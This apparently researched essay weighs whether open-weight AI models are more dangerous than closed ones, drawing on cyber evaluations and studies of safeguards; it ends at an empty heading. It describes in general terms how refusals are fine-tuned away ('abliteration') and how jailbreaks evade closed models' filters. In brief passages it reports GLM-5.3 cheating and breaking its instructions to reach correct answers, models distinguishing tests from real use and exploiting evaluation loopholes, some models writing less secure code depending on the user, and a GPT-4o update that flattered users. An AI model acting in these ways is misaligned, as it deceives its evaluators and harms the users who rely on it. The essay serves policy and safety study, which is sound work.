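# Are open AI models more dangerous than closed ones? The public belief and the security evidence

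## What is compared, and the argument in four premises

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model, or open model for short, is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service. DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is open, and the Claude models, from the American company Anthropic, are closed.

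Many people believe that open models are more dangerous than closed ones, mainly because criminals and hostile governments could use them to carry out cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. This belief has influenced policy since the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open model, came close to the best American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the US administration considered measures against such models, while dozens of companies urged it not to restrict them.

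### Weights, services and downloads

To answer a question, a computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights in a long, fixed sequence of calculations, and uses the result to produce the next piece of text. It repeats this process for each piece. The program that does these calculations is short. Almost everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights, including any tendency to decline harmful requests. Developers produce this tendency through refusal training, which changes only the weights.

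A closed model runs on computers that the developer controls. People send it requests through an app, and programs send them through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use the developer's service. Only the model's answers are sent back. The developer can therefore put safeguards (measures against misuse) around the model as well as in it. The developer can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, ban an account, fix a weakness for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Researchers call this arrangement "structured access", which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to a paper by Shevlane.

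Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without any of that. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control all your dealings with it. Users who have the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the developer sees none of their requests. This privacy is useful to hospitals with confidential records, but also to criminals. Researchers can inspect the model's internal workings. Users can also train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), whether to adapt it to a minority language or to remove its refusals. Malicious fine-tuning is training that makes a model better at harmful tasks, or willing to do them.

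The user can also copy the weights and pass them on, so a release is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open models have "no undo button". Websites that host models can remove them, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, counts as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers. But removal does not stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

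In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) identify five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Open models are more widely accessible, allow more customisation and can run locally, and their developers can neither rescind access nor monitor use. Most of the benefits and dangers that people attribute to open models stem from at least one of these properties.

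People who download an open model may not be able to run it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to be powerful enough for large models. Many users therefore rent an open model from a company that runs it for them, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the hosts. These hosts know which models their customers use, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them, as Kapoor and colleagues note. An open model used this way is much like a closed one, except that a user who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or buy the hardware.

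### Open-weight, open-source and the grades between

People often call all of these models "open-source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source software, has published a definition for AI. It requires that everyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and the training data, or a full account of any data it cannot share. This information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open models do not meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come without training code and under a restrictive licence.

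The weights matter most to the question of danger, because a person needs them to run or retrain the model. Licence terms matter less. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work anyway.

Solaiman sets out six grades of access: fully closed, staged release, access through an app, access through an API, downloadable weights, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a grade in which customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's API without holding the weights, and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example. A model can also become more open against its developer's wishes. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage.

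Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), call the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy" for this reason. That seems right as a description of the options, but one step on the scale differs from the rest. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places it at the point where the public can download the weights. After that, the developer can no longer update filters, cut off users or shut the system down.

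### Four questions in one sentence

"Open models are more dangerous than closed ones" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

The narrowest question is whether the same model is more dangerous with its weights published than with them withheld. A developer faces this question just before releasing a model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* addresses it when it says that some politicians believe open models are riskier than "equally powerful closed models", a belief it rejects. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the usual reasons for the belief: guardrails are very hard to apply to open models, monitoring is hard too, and nobody can withdraw the weights. These reasons apply however capable the model is, though the amount of harm at stake does depend on its capability.

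One can instead compare today's open models with today's closed models. This comparison has to account for capability, because the two groups are not equally strong. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the most capable models in its cybersecurity tests have consistently been closed. On this evidence, the frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at a given date, are closed, and the best open models trail them by some months on the same tests. That delay is the capability gap. Any new release can change it, so an answer to this question needs a date.

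A legislator must decide a different question, whether a world that permits open release is more dangerous than one that forbids it. The answer depends on who would obey a ban, what defenders and researchers would lose, and how much power would collect in the few companies that run closed models. One can think that publishing weights adds danger and still oppose a ban. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by dozens of other companies, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues against prohibition. It also appeals to an old objection to security by obscurity, which means relying on the secrecy of a system's design to keep it safe. Amodei did not sign the letter and considers the risks greater, but he opposes banning American firms from using Chinese open models because those firms are unlikely to be the attackers.

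It is also unclear what a ban would consist of, or whether a government could carry one out (Meyers, 2026, *Where the Weight Lies*). The closest thing to a current example is a set of draft Chinese rules, described in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), that would put some advanced models under export control. The thresholds include two trillion parameters or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs and apps. The rules were not final in October 2026, but they show that a state can try to restrict the transfer of a model without restricting its use as a service.

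Finally, the firm that runs the model worries that the model might harm the firm itself by leaking data, obeying instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document, or writing insecure code. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent testing found Chinese open models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request despite its refusal training.) Several of the Chinese models also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. These results compare Chinese models with American ones, so they are not a finding about openness.

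Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, makes a similar complaint about a US congressional report on these models. He thinks the report's warning that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems applies to any AI system. He is reassured that firms appear to plan for this. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. A firm that runs an open model does take on some risks that come with openness. It has to install fixes itself, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it. But the firm can keep its data in-house, and no supplier can alter or retire the model.

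Two models from 2026 show how much the answers can differ. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model when AISI tested it, and performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, is the stronger of the two. AISI saw with it one of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing models, and Anthropic held it back from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

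GLM-5.2 looks riskier than an imaginary version of itself that its developer offers only as a service, because nobody can monitor or recall every copy of the real one. But Mythos Preview, a closed model, could do more damage than GLM-5.2 in an attacker's hands. The attacker would have to get past Anthropic's controls or steal the weights, so the comparison depends on how hard those two things are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, though it doubts that current security would hold against the most capable attackers. A ban on open release might stop the next GLM but would do nothing about Mythos Preview. And for a company that must keep its records on its own machines, GLM-5.2 may be the safer choice, regardless of what a criminal could do with either model.

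### The argument

The common case against open models is mostly an answer to the narrowest question, about one and the same model. With cyberattack as the harm, it runs:

1. Publishing a model's weights gives attackers abilities that they lacked.
2. The safeguards on closed models stop misuse, and those on open models cannot.
3. Attackers therefore turn to open models.
4. Attackers gain more from the access than defenders do.

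The argument's conclusion is that open models are more dangerous. The case for a ban needs a further premise, that the ban would keep the weights away from attackers. Judging today's open and closed models also requires allowing for the difference in their strength. The argument does not apply to the firm that runs the model for its own business.

The key word in the first premise is "lacked". Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the danger that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may still add little risk if attackers already have something as good. The marginal risk also depends on the attacker, since an ability that is new to a teenager with a laptop may have been available to an intelligence agency for ten years. Zhang proposes describing attackers by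 six attributes, including technical skill, money and time.

The second premise contains one claim about open models and another about closed ones. Cappos calls the safeguards on open models "effectively meaningless", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes safeguards outside the model, such as content filters, as trivial to disable. The claim about closed models tends to get less attention, but the argument needs it just as much. If attackers can jailbreak a closed model, or open a new account each time the developer bans the last one, the difference between the two kinds of model shrinks.

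The third premise, which often goes unstated, is about what attackers actually do. Zhang, who comes close to setting out the whole argument, writes that malicious actors *can* disable filters and fine-tune away refusals in secret. The argument requires that enough of them do so rather than use a closed model and accept the risks. An attacker choosing a tool presumably cares about its strength, price and convenience, as well as who might be watching.

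The last premise concerns the offence–defence balance, or whether a widely available technology helps attackers or defenders more. The other three premises imply that attackers, and perhaps defenders too, become more capable, but not which effect is larger. Zhang gives the standard reason for pessimism, that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to cover every route. The companies behind the July letter disagree. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparably strong models to detect and simulate attacks, and open models give more defenders access to them. Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders and thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a weapon might take far less time to make than a vaccine, and wants testing before release to settle the question.

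## How much danger a release adds to what already exists

The first premise is that publishing a model's weights gives attackers abilities they lacked. This may hold for some releases and not others, because attackers' other tools keep improving. In 2024, researchers had almost no evidence that open models added to what cyberattackers could already do. By late 2026 they had much more evidence, and some of it suggested that the models did. But most of this evidence came from tests on simulated targets, which cannot show how many criminals would use a model or how much damage they would do.

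### Six steps, applied to the search for software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step framework for marginal risk from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and with what resources. They applied the framework to the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break in.

An analyst first identifies the threat and who is behind it. Here, a lone hacker, a small group or a state might use a tool to find vulnerabilities automatically. The analyst then looks at the risk that exists without open models, which was already substantial. Fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of odd input to make it fail, have found vulnerabilities for many years. Anyone can download Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a network by attacking it. Sophisticated attackers often used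 automated tools already.

The third step is to examine existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software and fix the flaws they find, and companies can pay outsiders to report others. Defenders also layer their protections so a flaw in one layer does not expose everything behind it.

The analyst then asks what open models add. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability discovery with open models. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. Kapoor and colleagues also considered how much misuse a closed model would have prevented. Its developer can monitor requests, but security professionals look for vulnerabilities too, so the developer has to work out which customers mean harm.

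The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more of a program's code, and Google was using them to explain what suspicious files do. The authors expected machine-speed analysis to favour defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The final step is to state the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the offence–defence balance.

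On those assumptions, the marginal risk of open models for vulnerability discovery was low. The paper did not extend this finding to all of cybersecurity, because other risks, such as writing malware, need their own analysis. But it used the same framework to assess fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and the available defences were weak.

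They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged all but one incomplete. The cybersecurity study, by Seger and colleagues, described the threat but offered no evidence of the marginal risk. An incomplete analysis may still reach the right answer, so they concluded that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk in most areas, which is a weaker claim than that the risk is low. They acknowledge that the framework cannot weigh a release's risks against its benefits and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

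The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, reached a similar position in a 2024 report on open weights. In the chapter *Public Safety*, the agency concluded that the marginal cyber risk "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue the trend. The agency thought the largest near-term addition might be in phishing and other ways of tricking people, and that hackers might not want to spend time rebuilding their methods around a model. But modifying an open model takes far fewer resources than training a new one, and may be more practical than getting past a closed model's safeguards.

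Both assessments were made when open models were much weaker at hacking than they are now. The six steps are still useful, but the answers people gave in 2024 need rechecking.

### Ten successes or sixty

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists. Suppose that 1,000 people try to break into company networks each year, and that 50 succeed in the year before a model is released and 60 in the year after. Even if all 60 used the model, 50 would have succeeded without it, so the release accounts for 10 of the break-ins.

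Ten extra successes are still an increase of a fifth, and the count leaves out other ways the model could add harm. If the model lets the original 50 successful attackers do twice as much damage, the harm rises even though the number of successes does not. An easier method may also attract more attackers. If 1,500 people try and 6% succeed, there are 90 successes, 40 more than before.

The result also depends on the alternative to the release. Suppose the developer had instead offered the same model as a closed service, and jailbreaks had raised the success rate to 5.7%. Then 57 attackers would have succeeded even without the published weights, so publishing them accounts for only 3 of the 10 successes the model added. If the closed service's safeguards had held the rate to 5.1%, publishing the weights would account for 9. This is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed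 release is safe.

A more serious objection is that small increases add up over several releases. Suppose five open models appear one after another, and each raises the success rate by one percentage point. Each adds 10 successes, so each developer can fairly call its own contribution small. But after the fifth release, 100 attackers succeed instead of 50, and an analyst who compares each model only with the previous one will miss that doubling.

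One remedy is to measure from a fixed starting point, such as the year before the first release. But that exaggerates how much any one developer can prevent, because 90 attackers would still have succeeded if the fifth developer had kept its weights private. The smaller number is right for a developer deciding about one model, but a government deciding whether to allow open release at all needs the larger one, provided its rule would have stopped all five releases.

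### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) also warn about accumulation in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study OpenAI conducted on its open model gpt-oss before releasing it. Other developers had estimated the possible harm of their open models by measuring how often the models refused unsafe requests. Because users can train refusals away, the OpenAI team did the malicious fine-tuning itself to find out how dangerous the model could become.

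The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on expert material and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a program or website to find a hidden piece of text.

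They compared the results with those of three existing open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" on its own risk scale. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The fine-tuning substantially improved gpt-oss's biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss was at most slightly better than the best existing open model on most tests, but clearly better on one that involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The researchers concluded that the release might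 add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The original model had not refused any of the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser seldom helped. Every version scored below o3. In the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Most failures happened because the models wasted time, mishandled their tools or gave up too soon, which had little to do with hacking. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might manage that while searching public code in private, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

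OpenAI was testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. The team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so these were probably more capable than their scores suggest, which would mean gpt-oss adds even less danger. But an attacker with better data or tools could have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did, so the test may also have underestimated the danger.

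Wallace and colleagues considered the marginal risk small, but they advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could make open models highly dangerous even if no single release added much risk. A later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, fits this pattern. According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it was worse at cyber tasks than the closed models GPT-5 and the older Opus 4, but better than earlier open models.

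### The British comparison of July 2026

For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test.

One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as cryptography, attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grouped them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

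GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The open models matched the same closed ones when AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task.

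The other kind of test, called a cyber range, is a simulated network that the model has to attack on its own. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates an expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best of its time.

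AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had given a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but it is uncertain by how much, because the two ranges overlap slightly and the newer one rests mainly on a single model.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a difference of more than 40 times. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. Even if a cheaper model is no more capable than those attackers already have, it can add to the danger by letting them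 try more often or attack more targets.

AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks had no defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-defended company. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or is bad at long tasks. The results cover only cybersecurity, so they can't be used to judge risks in biology.

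A gap measured in months is also hard to interpret because some months bring much more progress than others. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, which predate the jump that AISI saw in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Open models were a few months behind in July, but those months included the advances that worried people most. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those advances.

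### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the measurements since

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026, with its weights to follow. In the days between the two releases, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from "The Last Ones" and from ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives the model one of 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model tries to build an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The model earns credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any code they choose on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*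 gives the exact scores.

| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for the test, which ordinary customers cannot do. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, and an attacker may get less from the closed models than it shows.

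Kimi K3 was closer to the best American models in general ability than in hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain this. A US official had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so the answers used for distillation would have contained few examples of exploits. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

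In August, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, announced its next model, GLM-5.3, and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Anthropic then compared it with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own, and that it significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors.

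*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

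Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so its comparison calls for some caution. The numbers on the internal test are also very small. But CAISI separately found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model, and the improvement over earlier open models is large. In the July assessment, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 produced a full exploit on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 offered new help to attackers who could not get it from a closed model.

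Other measurements place GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. On that index, GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months before August, in January or February 2026, which was before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's figures suggest that GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months. Both estimates could be right, since a model can be unusually good at building exploits but weaker at the rest of an attack. Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January, which suggests that they lag further in cybersecurity.

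Test scores can also mislead when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multistage attacks in an evaluation by the testing company Irregular. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions to reach correct answers.

Meanwhile, closed models had advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately built-in attack route. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

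This test also had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards. It tested only OpenAI's models, so the result does not give a new figure for the gap. But it shows that a good result for an open model in August is a poor guide to how far that model trails in December.

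### Why the best models have been closed, and what it takes to run one

Publishing a model's weights does not make it weaker. If the developer of the best model published it tomorrow, the gap between open and closed models would disappear. Developers seem to keep the weights of their best models private mostly for economic reasons. The most capable models tend to be very large and expensive to train, and a company that has paid for one can earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away. Safety concerns are another reason, as with Mythos Preview. Distillation, where it happens, would also tend to keep open models behind, because a developer cannot train a model on a closed model's answers until the closed model exists.

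In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an Interconnects response to the alarm that followed Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as fixed. He expected the best open models to fall further behind in general ability. He put the largest open models at about one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and the leading closed ones at three to five trillion, and larger models bring new technical problems in training. But he thought open models might keep up better in cybersecurity, because much of the skill comes from programming, and developers can train a model on the large amount of publicly available code. He said he did not know how much special expertise had gone into Mythos Preview.

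He also argued that weights alone do not reproduce what a model can do. An attacker still needs a harness (the software that lets the model use tools) and enough computing power to run the model. He guessed that a model like Mythos Preview might have eight trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end chips, costing about $10,000 a day. He warned against treating these figures as facts. If they are roughly right, many more people could download such a model than could run it.

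The size of recent open models supports him to some extent. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Tom's Hardware notes that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take enormous computing power. Still, a successful criminal group could probably afford $10,000 a day for a while.

Attackers can also pay a company to run the model instead of buying the hardware. In AISI's tests, a full attempt to break into a company network with GLM-5.2 cost tens of dollars at advertised prices. Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. But the company running the model may notice the attack, so the need for computing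 power reduces the marginal risk most from attackers who are poor and want to stay hidden.

The harness, meaning the software around a model, may be less of an obstacle because people can keep improving it after the weights are out. A test on the day of release will miss those improvements. By August, Lambert himself described GLM-5.3 as a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of very strong cyber capabilities, in a post that traeai quoted.

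### What defenders can do with the gap

When a closed model becomes able to find a new class of vulnerability, its developer can give defenders access before anyone publishes a comparable open model. The defenders can search their own software, report the flaws, write patches and get users to install them. If they finish in time, many of the easiest flaws to exploit will be gone when attackers download an equally capable open model. AISI calls the interval between the closed model and its open equivalent preparation time. Its July estimate implied that open models might match the abilities of the April models between August and November, and on Anthropic's figures GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end of that range.

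Before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in that time. Z.ai similarly let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before the public got the weights, but its delay was much shorter, only two weeks.

The time this gap gives defenders is useful only to those who can get the closed model or who receive fixes from someone who can. Once a flaw is found, the affected products still have to be fixed. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may run the same equipment for fifteen years, and some products no longer have anyone to fix them. The gap also gives no protection against an attacker who can already misuse the closed model.

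## Safeguards on open and on closed models

How easily an attacker can misuse a closed model depends on its safeguards. The second premise is that these safeguards stop misuse and those on open models cannot. The premise is largely right about open models, and this is the strongest part of the case against publishing weights. It is roughly right for some developers of closed models and badly wrong for others.

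### In the weights or around them

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers use several at once and hope that one will catch what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes this strategy, known as defence in depth, and sorts safeguards by the stage at which a developer applies them. For comparing open and closed models, it is more useful to distinguish safeguards in the weights, which are copied along with them, from those that are part of the developer's service.

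Two kinds of safeguard are built into a model's weights. Before training, a developer can filter the training data, for example by removing papers on dangerous viruses, so the model never learns from them. Later, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the kind they rated highly. If the raters rate a refusal above instructions for making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse, but it doesn't forget what it learned about nerve agents.

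The other safeguards are part of the service: filtering, monitoring, banning customers, releasing safer versions and withdrawing the model. Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to come back under another name.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Weights | Stays, but further training can restore some of the missing knowledge |
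| Refusal training | Weights | Stays until a user removes it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Service | Work only if whoever runs the model keeps them on |
| Monitoring | Service | Developer sees nothing on private hardware |
| Identity checks and bans | Service | Possible only at companies that host the model |
| Safer versions | Service | Users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Service | Does not affect existing copies |

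Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests to a closed model. Refusal training stops 80% of them, filters stop 90% of the rest, and monitoring later catches 75% of those that got an answer. Then 200 requests get past the refusals, 20 get past the filters, and 5 go unnoticed. If the same people download the model and train away its refusals, they get answers to all 1,000, and the developer learns of none. This calculation overstates the closed model's safety because it assumes that the layers fail independently, but a request that disguises its purpose may get past both the refusals and the filters. Even so, imperfect safeguards stop some requests, and publishing the model removes most of those safeguards.

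### Why a release cannot be undone

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control over the safeguards in the service, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly when asked to work out how a program functions, but AISI easily got past these refusals.

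Removing a model's refusals is common enough to have a name, "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open model has such a version. Some listings are based on the same original model, and not all users are criminals, since some simply dislike a model that lectures them. But attackers don't need to know how to remove refusals, because one skilled person can do it and upload the result for everyone else. A safeguard that takes an expert a month to remove may therefore protect the public for only about a month.

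Developers of closed models can correct their mistakes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

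Because published weights cannot be recalled, anyone can try new attacks on them later. An open model's safeguards therefore also have to withstand methods that nobody has invented yet. The developer has to anticipate all of these before publication, whereas the developer of a closed model can respond to each new attack as it appears.

This makes testing before release especially important, but such testing has become less reliable. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. A developer may notice a missed capability once customers start to use a closed model, but may never find out if the model is open. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle even to track how far an open model has spread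 and how people use it, because users modify it, combine it with other software and pass it on, often across borders.

AISI concludes that publishing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That seems right, though irreversibility matters less for a weak model, because few people would want to recall it.

### Monitoring at work: Anthropic's disclosure of biological misuse

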